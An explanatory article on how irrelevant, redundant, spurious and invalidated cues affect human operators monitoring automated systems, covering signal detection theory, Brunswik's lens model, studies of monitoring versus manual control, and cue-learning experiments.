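# Irrelevant cues in the human monitoring of automated systems

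## What does an operator judge, and when is a cue irrelevant?

Automated systems do much of the routine work in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants, while people called operators watch over them and step in when something goes wrong. Operators can seldom see a fault directly. A bearing wears out inside its casing, and a wrong figure in a machine-written summary looks like any other figure. Operators therefore infer faults from cues they can perceive, such as gauge readings, alarms, trends on a screen, smells, the sound of a motor, or the wording of AI-generated text. Some of these cues are irrelevant because they don't indicate, or no longer indicate, whether a fault is present. Irrelevant cues can still affect an operator's decision, and human factors researchers, who study people at work with machines, try to establish when and why.

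In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) already described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and she argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her as saying that two kinds of task remain for the operator, monitoring and taking over. Both tasks depend on noticing that something is wrong.

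### One plant, two judgments

Imagine a plant that supplies cooling water to a factory. An electric pump pushes the water through a heat exchanger, and an automatic controller opens or closes a valve to hold the outlet temperature at 18 °C. The operator sits next door, with a screen that shows the flow, outlet temperature, valve position and pump vibration. The operator can also hear the pump through the wall.

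An operator judges both the process and the automation with its instruments. If a flow reading drops by a tenth, the pump may be failing, or the pump may be fine and the flow meter may have drifted. An operator who suspects the pump starts the standby pump, while one who suspects the meter leaves the pump alone and sends for a technician.

A cue can be relevant to whether a sensor is working but irrelevant to whether the pump is working, or the reverse, so a cue can only be called irrelevant to a particular judgment. Real flow always fluctuates a little, so a flow trace that has not moved by a hundredth of a litre for an hour is strong evidence of a dead sensor, but on its own it is no evidence about the pump. A grinding noise through the wall is evidence of a fault in the pump but, on its own, not in the sensor. If the noise is loud and the flow reading is perfectly normal, however, the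 combination is a reason to suspect the sensor too.

Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing*, modelled how a pilot judges from an instrument's readings that something has failed. Their model pilot forms an expectation of each reading from the dynamics of the aeroplane, subtracts it from the reading he observes, and adds up the differences over time until the total is large enough to declare a failure. His observations become noisier as he divides his attention among several instruments. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews failure-detection research and describes the accompanying experiment, in which two pilots flew fully automated landings in a simulator while the experimenters introduced errors into the glide slope or airspeed indicator. The pilots detected larger errors sooner and tended to find glide slope errors faster. Two pilots is a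 very small sample, but the model shows that this judgment requires an expectation of what the instrument should read.

### Validity, weight and four kinds of cue

An operator tries to infer the true state of the system, such as whether a pump is failing. A cue is anything the operator can perceive and use to infer that state. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is statistically related to the true state in a given setting, and cue weight is how much the cue changes the operator's judgment. The distinction goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains that validity and weight can correspond in this model but do not have to. For example, pump vibration may be highly valid but have no weight for an operator who never opens the display page that shows it.

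An irrelevant cue is one that does not change the probability of the true state, given the other cues available. If T is the true state, C the cue and S the other cues, then C is irrelevant when

P(T | C, S) = P(T | S)

for every value that C and S can take. The colour of the paint on the pump casing is a safe example. Three other kinds of cue are easy to confuse with it.

A redundant cue is valid but repeats what another cue already provides. If the same flow meter drives a number on the screen and a bar on the wall panel, an operator who has read the number learns nothing new from the bar.

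A spurious cue has accompanied the true state by coincidence or because of a third factor. Suppose the pump has tripped on five hot afternoons, and each time the operator had heard the roof fans roaring. Hot weather increases the load on the pump and speeds up the fans. If the owner later puts the fans on a timer, they will still roar, but the roar will no longer be related to the pump. Until then, the roar has some validity for an operator without an outdoor thermometer. A pure coincidence, such as three trips during the same colleague's shift, never had any validity, although it may seem to in so small a sample.

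An invalidated cue is one that used to be valid. For example, damp gets into the cable of a pump's vibration sensor, and the reading settles at a healthy-looking value whatever the pump does. The reading now has zero validity for judging the state of the pump, but the operator may still give it the same weight, having seen it rise before failures for years. When the operator is judging the instruments, however, the flat trace is now good evidence of a sensor fault.

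### Two hard cases for the definition

The definition can misclassify a cue that is valid alone but adds nothing once another is known. Suppose a shut-off valve sometimes sticks and does not follow the controller's command. The panel displays the command and has an "open" lamp and a "closed" lamp, exactly one of which is lit. The operator needs the command and either one of the lamps. Each lamp adds nothing once the other is known, so the definition makes both irrelevant, yet an operator who ignored both could not detect a stuck valve.

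Machine learning researchers faced the same difficulty in choosing which inputs a learning algorithm should use. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, constructed a puzzle with this structure and applied four definitions of relevance to it. One definition made every input irrelevant, another made every input relevant, and two kept only the input that corresponds to the command. They therefore distinguished two degrees of relevance. An input is strongly relevant if removing it always reduces accuracy, and weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds something to at least one subset of the others. Only an input that adds nothing to any subset is irrelevant. The command is then strongly relevant and each lamp weakly relevant, which fits practice well, because when the bulb in one lamp burns out, the other lamp becomes indispensable.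 The word "available" in the definition of an irrelevant cue therefore matters, and a cue that is useless only while its duplicate works is better described as redundant.

A second instrument can add information even if it measures the same thing as the first. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, consider two measurements with independent errors, each of which separates two classes by 2 standard deviations. Averaging them leaves the distance between the classes unchanged and shrinks the spread by a factor of √2, so the separation rises to about 2.8. If the two measurements share all their error, averaging gains nothing. An operator therefore has reason to look at a second flow meter, but not at a second display of the first one.

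The opposite problem is that cues useless alone can be informative in combination. Suppose the true flow is 100 litres per second with a sound pump and 90 with a failing one, and the meter reads 10 too low whenever its housing is hot, which happens half the time regardless of the pump's condition. A reading of 90 then means either a failing pump with a cold housing or a sound pump with a hot one, and it does not change the probability of failure. Neither does the housing temperature alone. But when the reading is 90, the pump is failing if the housing is cold and sound if it is hot. An operator or display designer who tested cues one at a time would discard the housing temperature. Guyon and Elisseeff show that two variables can be informative together even when both are useless alone, as with the valve command and the valve position if the valve is open half the time. A cue that does not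 correlate with faults may therefore still be relevant.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

An operator's decisions show whether a cue helps or harms. Signal detection theory sorts these decisions into four outcomes: hits (reporting a real fault), false alarms (reporting a fault that is not there), misses (not reporting a real fault) and correct rejections (not reporting a fault when there is none). The theory assumes that faulty cases give the operator more evidence of a fault on average than fault-free cases, though the amounts overlap, and that the operator reports a fault when the evidence passes a threshold.

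Two quantities describe the operator's performance. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence in faulty and in sound cases, in standard deviations. In the simple model, where the evidence has equal spread in both, d' equals z(H) − z(F). H and F are the shares of faulty and sound cases, respectively, that the operator reports as faulty, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. The response threshold, c, equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is zero when the operator sets the threshold midway between the two averages and positive when the operator demands more evidence. The counts below are invented, for three operators who each judge 100 hours with a failing pump and 1,000 hours with a sound one.

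| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 159 | 841 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 23 | 977 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 159 | 841 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

B and C both detect half of the faults. B separates good hours from bad ones as well as A does, but requires more evidence before reporting a fault. C gives as many false alarms as A and still misses half the faults. With a more lenient threshold, C would detect more of them but give even more false alarms, about 500 to match A's 84 hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, draw this distinction between threshold and sensitivity in research on vigilance, where a fall in the detection rate over a long watch has often been mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. They also warn that if an observer gives almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter threshold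 cannot lower that number any further, and the change becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity. Monitoring tasks with rare faults are prone to this problem.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that payoffs also affect the threshold. An operator whose manager complains about every needless shutdown has a reason to behave like B. A's threshold also looks less attractive when faults are rare, because only 84 of A's 243 reports are correct, compared with 50 of B's 73.

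An irrelevant cue can lower d' or shift the threshold for the worse. Suppose that the useful evidence gives a d' of 2, and that the operator adds to it, with weight w, an irrelevant cue that varies at random with the same standard deviation. The distance between the averages stays at 2 but the spread grows, so d' falls to 2/√(1 + w²), which is 1.8 for a weight of one half and 1.4 for a weight of one. A cue that is the same in every hour, such as a poster about last year's breakdown, adds no spread, so it can only shift the threshold.

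*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same analysis outside the control room, to people who must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. Inaccuracy and unfairness are again two true states, and a cue to inaccuracy need not be a cue to unfairness.

### Watching compared with controlling by hand

The cues available to an operator depend partly on what the operator is doing. Someone who works the valve by hand notices how the temperature changes after each turn, while someone who monitors sees only the result of the controller's adjustments. The controller may even remove a cue. With a fixed valve, the outlet temperature would rise as the pump weakened. The controller opens the valve further to keep the outlet at 18 °C, so the temperature looks normal and the evidence of the weakening pump is in the valve position.

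Kessel and Wickens (1978), in *The Internal Model*, tested the difference with 18 students. Some students used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target on a screen, and others watched a simulated autopilot do so. Now and then the computer changed how the cursor responded to control inputs, and the students pressed a trigger when they noticed. Those who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately. Practice in steering also improved later monitoring. Three days of monitoring did not improve a control group's further monitoring, and it gave students who went on to steer only a small, transient benefit. Kessel and Wickens (1982) conclude in the journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues.

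Kessel and Wickens attributed the advantage mainly to proprioception, the sense of one's own movement and force. In an earlier experiment, where the same people had both steered and monitored, the advantage was only about a fifth as large, and they suspected that those subjects had been attending to "non-relevant, visual cues" at the expense of feel. This is an inference from comparing two experiments, and the visual cues were probably not irrelevant in the strict sense, since monitors had nothing else to go on. More likely, the subjects gave them too much weight. A follow-up experiment reported by Gawron weakens the explanation further, because detection was no worse with a joystick that had no resistance than with one that had 520 grams of it.

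Experiments in a landing simulator gave the opposite result. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, had pilots land in simulated low visibility while manually controlling the lateral axis, the longitudinal axis, both or neither. The pilots detected a failure significantly faster in an axis they were monitoring than in one they were flying. According to Gawron, the 15 professional pilots missed failures only in manually controlled axes. Workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored (Gawron reports the opposite, but the original abstract is explicit). Workload does not fully explain the difference in detection, since Ephrath and Curry separated its effect from that of the pilot's role and found that the role had the dominant effect.

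In 1981 William Rouse suggested a way to reconcile the two results, which Gawron quotes and finds eminently plausible. He proposed that controlling by hand is an advantage when it gives the person extra signs of a failure and leaves enough spare attention to notice them. Otherwise it only takes attention away. The students had one cursor to follow and could relate its every movement to their own hand, while the pilots had to land an aircraft. Rouse's conjecture fits both results, but he formed it after seeing them, and the studies also differ in their subjects and in the failures they used. It fits a later study by Parasuraman and colleagues less well. As Gawron summarises that study, subjects did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand alongside an engine-status task. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they also did the engine task by hand, and less than 40% when they monitored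 its automation. Doing everything by hand was presumably more demanding, but it required them to look at the engine gauges.

Lower workload does not guarantee that an operator is ready to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation was associated with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after a return to manual control.

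How a failure presents itself strongly affects how well monitors detect it. In a simulator study that Gawron also reviews, Vreuls and colleagues (1968) introduced autopilot failures during final approach. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures when the autopilot slowly drove the aircraft off course and 39 of 216 when it went dead. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to detect a dead autopilot, compared with 7 for the slow drift. A dead autopilot produces no movement of its own for the pilot to notice. Adding the caution light reduced misses.

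## How is the weight given to a cue measured?

Researchers measure cue weights by comparing many of an operator's judgments with the cues present at the time, usually within Brunswik's lens model. A single decision seldom reveals the weights, because an operator who starts the standby pump while the vibration is high and the roof fans are loud may have responded to either cue or to both. If vibration and fan noise vary separately over a hundred hours, the pattern of decisions shows how much each one affects the operator's choices.

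### The lens model and its equation

Brunswik developed the lens model for research on visual perception, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe it as symmetrical. The cues stand in the middle, like a lens between an object and an observer. Lines on one side connect the cues to the true state and represent their validities, and lines on the other connect them to the judgment and represent their weights. Accuracy is the correlation between judgment and true state over many cases. In an early application in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' test scores was 0.47.

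That figure alone does not explain why the psychologists were not more accurate. They may have relied on the wrong features or used the right ones erratically, or the features may contain little information about intelligence. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates these possibilities:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

To obtain the terms, a researcher fits two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the true state and the other predicting the operator's judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms as follows:

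- r, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the true state.
- Re, or environmental predictability, is the multiple correlation between the cues and the true state. It is the accuracy of the best linear combination of the cues.
- Rs, or consistency, is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. It equals 1 if the operator always applies the same linear rule.
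- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the operator's weights are proportional to the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the true state and of the judgments that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the operator uses a valid cue that the researcher left out.

Karelaia and Hogarth averaged these terms over 259 task environments from 78 papers (the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249). Mean achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rs at 0.80, Re at 0.79 and C at 0.05. G·Re, the accuracy people would reach by applying their own weights with perfect consistency and using nothing else, averaged 0.64. Inconsistency therefore lowered accuracy by more than whatever the regressions missed raised it. These averages are approximate.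 *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error or for dichotomization, the reduction of a graded quantity to two categories. Fault monitoring often involves dichotomization, because the operator reports either a fault or no fault.

### From judgments to weights

Imagine that the operator of the cooling plant rates the likelihood of a failing pump from 0 to 100, once an hour for 100 hours. The researcher notes the cues at each rating and finds the coefficients that best reproduce the ratings:

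rating = b₀ + b₁·flow + b₂·valve position + b₃·vibration + b₄·fan noise + error

A coefficient of 8 for vibration means that the rating rises by 8 points for each additional millimetre per second, if the other cues stay the same. Coefficients for cues measured in different units, such as litres and millimetres per second, are not directly comparable, so the researcher multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its cue and divides by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the standard deviations are 1.5 millimetres per second for vibration and 20 points for the ratings, the standardised weight of vibration is 8 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.6.

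Even when an operator ignores an irrelevant cue, its weight will rarely be exactly zero, because small samples contain chance correlations. With four uncorrelated cues and an Rs of 0.8, the standard error of a weight is about 0.06 for 100 ratings and 0.12 for 30. A weight of 0.1 for fan noise, estimated from 30 ratings, would therefore be no evidence that the operator uses fan noise as a cue.

### What weight should a cue have?

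The regression for the true state provides one standard for comparison. Bayes' theorem provides a more general one, which does not require linear relations. If T is a fault, C the cue and S the other cues, then

odds of T after C = odds of T before C × P(C | T, S) / P(C | not T, S)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the pump is failing in one hour out of 11, so the odds of failure are 1 to 10, and vibration is high in 60% of failing hours and 6% of sound ones. High vibration then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds to 1 to 1. Low vibration has a ratio of 40/94, or 0.43, so it lowers the odds. Once the fans run on a timer, they are loud in the same share of failing and sound hours. Their noise then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, which is the definition of an irrelevant cue in terms of odds. The operator should therefore give it no weight.

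The logarithms of likelihood ratios add up, so the logarithm is a natural measure of the weight a cue's value should have. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a value with a ratio of 1 should have zero weight. Because the ratio also depends on S, a redundant cue has a ratio of 1 as well once the operator has read its duplicate.

People do not reliably weight cues by how informative they are. In experiments from the dissertation *Detection of visual signals consisting of multiple information sources*, observers judged displays of 3, 6, 9 or 15 elements, some more diagnostic than others. They gave the more diagnostic elements more weight only when the display had three elements, and even then the adjustment was small compared with the optimal one. With more elements, they weighted all of them equally.

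### What an irrelevant cue costs

In this example, two uncorrelated cues are both in standard units. The first correlates 0.8 with the true state and the second 0. An operator who uses only the first cue, always in the same way, has an accuracy of 0.80. Another operator forms each judgment as 0.9 times the first cue plus 0.436 times the second. (The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the judgments also have a standard deviation of 1.) The second cue adds variation that is uncorrelated with the true state, so accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With equal weights of 0.707, accuracy is 0.57. In all four rows of the table, Re is 0.8 and C is zero.

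| How the operator judges | G | Rs | Accuracy r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant cue only, consistently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.436, consistently | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Relevant cue only, inconsistently | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Equal weights, consistently | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The irrelevant cue lowers G and erratic judgment lowers Rs, but the two effects can be separated only if the researcher has recorded the cue. If the analysis omits it, its influence becomes unexplained variation in the judgments. The operator with weights of 0.9 and 0.436 then gets a G of 1 and an Rs of 0.9, and cannot be distinguished from the inconsistent operator. A low Rs may therefore result from an unrecorded irrelevant cue.

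Signal detection theory leads to the same loss. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, shows that when an observer adds two independent cues, the averages add in proportion to the weights and the variances in proportion to their squares. With sensitivities d'₁ and d'₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the result is

d' = (w₁·d'₁ + w₂·d'₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

When the second cue has a d' of 0, the formula gives the same fall from 2 to 1.41 as before with equal weights, and a fall to 1.8 with weights of 0.9 and 0.436. In each case, the fraction of the original sensitivity that the operator keeps equals the value of G in the table. The formula assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent. Jones also warns that different ways of combining cues often predict similar sensitivity, so a d' of 1.41 is compatible with the operator having used an irrelevant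 cue but does not prove it.

A constant feature, like the poster about last year's breakdown, shifts only the threshold. If a new screen design with an orange frame made every hour look half a standard deviation worse, an operator with a d' of 2 and a threshold of zero would report 93% of faults instead of 84%, but would also give false alarms in 31% of sound hours instead of 16%. Sensitivity would still be 2, but the threshold, c, would move to −0.5. The change does not affect the lens model equation, because adding a constant to every judgment does not alter a correlation. To detect it, researchers must compare sessions with and without the frame, or use a measure that penalises a shifted average.

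*Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis* (Owen, 2010) uses the lens model together with the skill score, a measure from weather forecasting. The score is r² minus one penalty for judgments that vary too much or too little and another for judgments that are too high or too low on average. With an r of 0.8 and no penalties, the score is 0.64. If the average judgment is half a standard deviation too high, the score drops by 0.25 to 0.39.

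### A scale for cues with two values

Many control-room cues have only two values, such as a lamp that is lit or dark. For these cues, Edgell, Neace and colleagues, in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, measure validity and weight on the same scale, from 0 to 0.5, and call the weight utilization. If half of all cases are faulty, and a fault is present in 70% of cases with the lamp lit and 30% with it dark, then the probability of a fault in each state differs from the base rate of 0.5 by 0.2, so the lamp's validity is 0.2. An irrelevant lamp has a validity of 0, and one that predicts faults perfectly has a validity of 0.5. Utilization is calculated in the same way from the operator's answers, so an operator who reports a fault in 62% of cases with the lamp lit and 38% with it dark has a utilization of 0.12.

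Equal validity does not guarantee equal utilization. Edgell and colleagues had 118 students diagnose fictitious patients in 400 trials, using test results shown as the colour, shape and size of a figure. Two of the three cues had a validity of 0.2 and the third had none. When shape and size were the valid cues, their utilization in the last 80 trials was 0.13 for shape and 0.06 for size. In this experiment a circle usually meant the disease called "O". In a second experiment, with 121 students, it usually meant "X", and the utilization of shape fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. Shape was as valid as before, so the resemblance between a circle and the letter O probably influenced the students.

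A utilization above the validity is not necessarily a mistake. With a single 0.7/0.3 lamp, an operator who always follows the lamp has a utilization of 0.5 and is right 70% of the time. An operator who reports a fault in 70% of cases when the lamp is in one state and 30% when it is in the other matches the validity of 0.2 but is right only 58% of the time. For an irrelevant cue, any utilization above zero is at best harmless, as when the operator uses the cue only to break ties. Learning experiments test whether practice brings utilization down to zero.

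### Correlated cues and combinations

Cues in a real plant tend to vary together. A worn bearing makes the pump both vibrate and grind, so the judgments of an operator who only listens will also correlate with vibration. Multiple regression addresses this by estimating the effect of each cue with the others held constant, but the estimates are less precise when the cues are correlated. If two cues correlate at 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are 2.3 times as large as for uncorrelated cues. If they correlate perfectly, like a number and a bar driven by the same meter, no analysis of the judgments can establish which one the operator uses.

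Correlation between cues also makes misplaced weight harder to detect from G. Suppose the load on the pump correlates 0.8 with failure, and the roar of the roof fans correlates 0.9 with the load but adds no information for anyone who knows the load. An operator who ignores the load and judges by the fans has a G of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.72, the same values as the operator who gave an irrelevant cue a weight of 0.436. If the owner then puts the fans on a timer, the accuracy of the operator who judges by them falls to zero. A high G shows that the weights work under present conditions, which can be true even when the operator relies on a spurious cue.

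Karelaia and Hogarth found that G was lower where cues overlapped, averaging 0.76 in tasks with a lot of overlap and 0.89 in tasks with none. One might expect the reverse, since wrong weights matter less when cues are correlated. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for the number of cues and the predictability of the task. The evidence for it is moderate, because the effect was clear in one type of regression (p = 0.009) but not in another (p = 0.072).

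A researcher with a simulator can remove the correlations between cues by varying each cue independently. This makes the estimates more precise, but the operator then sees combinations that never occur in the plant, such as a violently vibrating pump that makes no noise, and may weight the cues differently as a result. Brunswik objected to such experiments for this reason and argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

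A linear regression can miss cues that are informative only in combination. If the sticking shut-off valve is open half the time, for example, its command and position are informative only together, and the regression gives both a weight of zero. An operator who compares the two flawlessly then has an Re of 0, an Rs of 0 and a C of 1, so all of the operator's accuracy appears in the term for what the regressions missed. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess when cues do not simply add up. In this case, the researcher can solve the problem by entering the mismatch between command and position as a separate cue.

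C is especially worth checking for experienced operators, because an expert who looks inconsistent may be using something valid that the researcher overlooked. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to work out the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them.

### The lens model applied to monitoring

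Lens model analysis can also compare people with machines. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) reanalyses an earlier experiment on aircraft collision detection, treating possible alerting algorithms as additional judges of the same situations. The reanalysis reproduces the main effects from the original analysis of variance and gives more insight into which information people relied on. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model later extended the lens scheme to judgments about AI systems.

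Owen used the lens model to examine whether displays of past trends help people detect and diagnose failures. The 28 participants, most with little or no flying experience, watched an autopilot land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon in 60 one-minute scenarios. Twelve scenarios were normal. In the other 48, a fuel leak, a failed fuel pump, a stuck thruster or a faulty valve appeared after 10 to 50 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they noticed a failure and then chose one of the four as the diagnosis. They always had the ordinary flight display, and in half of the scenarios a second screen plotted the history of the readings.

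With the trend screen, participants detected failures significantly sooner, and correct diagnoses rose from 57% to 67%, with no increase in diagnosis time. About 80% of detection decisions were correct in both conditions. This is a weak result in itself, because 80% of the scenarios contained a failure, so a participant who pressed the button near the end of every scenario would have scored the same.

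For the lens analysis, Owen took the readings at the moment of each decision and expressed a trend as the area between the actual curve and the normal one. Consistency was significantly higher with the trend screen for both detection (p = 0.001) and diagnosis (p = 0.032). Neither achievement nor matching changed significantly. The participants seem to have applied their rules more consistently, but there is no evidence that the rules improved. False alarms increased for 75% of participants, although the overall effect could be due to chance (p = 0.082). If the effect is real, the additional graphs may have lowered the response threshold by giving participants more places to see something unusual.

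The consistency result also needs some caution. Owen had 30 detection judgments per person and condition, just enough for six cues under the rule of thumb of five cases per cue. With so few judgments, six unrelated cues would account for about a fifth of the variance in the judgments by chance. Environmental predictability (Re) also rose with the trend screen in the detection task, even though the kinds of failure were the same. This is probably because the cue values depended on when the participant pressed the button, so Re was not purely a property of the environment. Diagnosis often had even fewer cases, which Owen suggests as a reason why the gain in correct diagnoses did not show up in achievement.

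### Eye tracking and self-report

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. If an operator never opens the vibration page, the reading on it cannot have affected the judgment, so a researcher can remove it from the analysis. The recording can also show whether an operator reads the flow from the number or from the bar, which regression cannot. But the time an operator spends looking at a cue does not show how much weight they give it. They may look at a gauge for a long time because it is hard to read, or check it and rightly disregard it. An eye tracker also misses cues that are not visual, such as the grinding of a pump or the smell of hot insulation.

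Self-report has a different weakness, because people are, in Owen's view, notoriously poor at describing their own thinking. Owen therefore preferred measures based on decisions. In interviews after the experiment, most participants favoured the trend display because they felt they understood the evidence better, yet their detection decisions were no more accurate with it. Such answers are evidence of what people like and believe they use. They are more useful before the analysis than after it, because an operator may mention another cue, such as the sound of the fans, for the researcher to record.

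## Do people learn to ignore a cue that predicts nothing?

With practice, people rely less on a cue that predicts nothing, but in most experiments they do not stop using it altogether. Some of these experiments let people learn from experience which cues go with an outcome. Others ask for a single judgment from a written description of a case, with no chance to learn. Both kinds are relevant to operators, because they learn over the years which readings come before a fault, but at the start of a shift they may have to judge a pump from a colleague's notes.

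### Learning by trial and error

In multiple-cue probability learning, a participant repeatedly predicts an outcome from several cues and then sees the right answer, over hundreds of trials. In the task used by Edgell and colleagues, students diagnose fictitious patients. Each patient appears on the screen as a figure, such as a large red circle, and the student presses a button for disease X or disease O. The correct diagnosis appears 0.3 seconds later, and everything stays visible for another 1.5 seconds. The screen then goes blank for half a second before the next patient appears. Two of the three cues are valid. When they point to the same disease, that disease is correct in 90% of cases, and when they disagree, each disease is equally likely. The researchers warn the students that nobody can be right every time, but don't tell them that the third cue is useless.

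Castellan (1973), in *Multiple-cue probability learning with irrelevant cues*, used this method with 595 participants, who each completed 400 trials. They were split into 24 groups, two for each combination of the relevant cue's validity (four levels) and the number of irrelevant cues (three levels). Irrelevant cues made performance worse. The harm shrank with practice but did not disappear, and it was greatest when the relevant cue was moderately valid. This is plausible because people soon notice a highly valid cue, and they have little accuracy to lose when the relevant cue is barely valid.

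Several studies abstracted in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) also suggest that people use a cue even when it predicts nothing. Castellan and Edgell (1973) gave 512 students two cues and found that they attended to both even when one had no validity. Armelius and Armelius (1973) had 42 students reproduce the validities of the cues after a learning task. Their answers were generally close, but they greatly overestimated the useless cue when it was uncorrelated with the other one. However, Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) found that 29 nurses weighted three cues in the right order within 20 trials, including one whose true weight was zero. People can therefore learn quickly that an irrelevant cue matters less than the others and still give it some weight.

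Irrelevant cues can also distract people from the base rate, which is how often each outcome occurs overall. Edgell and Hennessey (1980, abstracted by Holzworth) showed 84 students either one or three irrelevant cues, and the more common outcome occurred in either 70% or 90% of trials. When the base rate was 70%, students used it less with three irrelevant cues than with one. When it was 90%, the irrelevant cues had little or no effect. This is mildly reassuring for monitoring, because automated systems usually work correctly far more than 90% of the time.

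The harm may come from having more cues to deal with, whether or not they are relevant. In six experiments, Edgell and colleagues (*Irrelevant Information in Probabilistic Categorization*, 1996) found that adding a second relevant cue reduced the use of the first even more than adding an irrelevant cue did. They concluded that task complexity was responsible. For a display designer, though, a second relevant cue, unlike an irrelevant one, also adds information that can make up for the loss.

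### Why feedback does not rule the cue out

Suppose one lamp on the cooling plant's panel always shows correctly whether the pump is failing, and a second lamp matches the pump's state half the time, by chance. The second lamp has a 50% chance of being wrong on each trial, so the chance that it makes no errors in five trials is 1 in 32. But if the first lamp is right only 70% of the time, a single error is not enough to identify the irrelevant lamp. After 20 trials, there is a 12% chance that the irrelevant lamp has been right at least as often as the relevant one. With three irrelevant lamps, the chance that at least one of them has done so is 27%.

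The chance that a single irrelevant lamp has matched the record of a predictive one falls to about 0.2% after 100 trials, so a participant with an accurate tally could have stopped using it long before trial 400. Probabilistic feedback alone explains why learning starts slowly, but not why people still use the cue at the end.

People may keep using such a cue partly because they test rules instead of counting how often it is right. Alm and Brehmer (1982), as abstracted in Holzworth, asked 48 students how they thought a cue was related to an outcome. The students had few hypotheses and often returned to ones they had already discarded. They behaved much the same when the outcome was random as when the cue correlated 0.40 with it. In two earlier experiments with 64 students, many did not discover that a random task was random, apparently because they had no adequate concept of randomness. If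 people take every wrong prediction as a sign that their rule is incomplete, they have a reason to try the unused cue again.

Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981) gave high school students memory aids and told them that the task was statistical. The students performed somewhat better, but they kept trying complicated rules to explain random fluctuations.

People can also keep using a useless cue because of a belief about how things work. In *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (2016), 107 students watched a game in which two computer players put tokens into three boxes. The students opened one box per round and guessed which player had won. One box predicted the winner in 75, 85, 95 or 100% of rounds, depending on the group, and the other two predicted nothing. In the version where the player with more tokens in the predictive box usually won, students in the 95% and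 100% groups soon learned to open that box. Over 400 rounds, the 75% and 85% groups improved only slightly, though they did better than chance. When these students opened a useless box, they still tended to bet on the player with more tokens in it.

That bet was reasonable given what the students knew. The instructions said that a player needed more tokens in two of the three boxes to win. If each box were an independent toss-up, the winner of any box would win the round 75% of the time. The useless boxes in the experiment did not follow this logic, but the students could not see that because they opened only one box per round. They also had no money at stake, so they risked little by exploring. An operator can be in a similar position with a cue that ought to matter, such as a reading from a part physically connected to the pump.

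Even people who have learned to rely on a valid cue may later rely more on a useless one. In an experiment by Andersson and Brehmer (1977, also abstracted by Holzworth), 32 students first learned a task with one valid and one useless cue. In a second stage, the cue relations stayed the same, but the students came to depend more on the useless cue. Earlier researchers had attributed such changes to the influence of a partner, but here they also occurred in students who worked alone.

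### The dilution effect

Irrelevant information also affects people who judge a case from a description. Adding uninformative items to informative ones weakens their judgments, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe the experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) that made it well known. Participants who read that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about his grade average. When the description also included details such as the number of plants he kept, their predictions moved towards the average, sometimes dramatically. In a pretest, other people had judged such details completely irrelevant.

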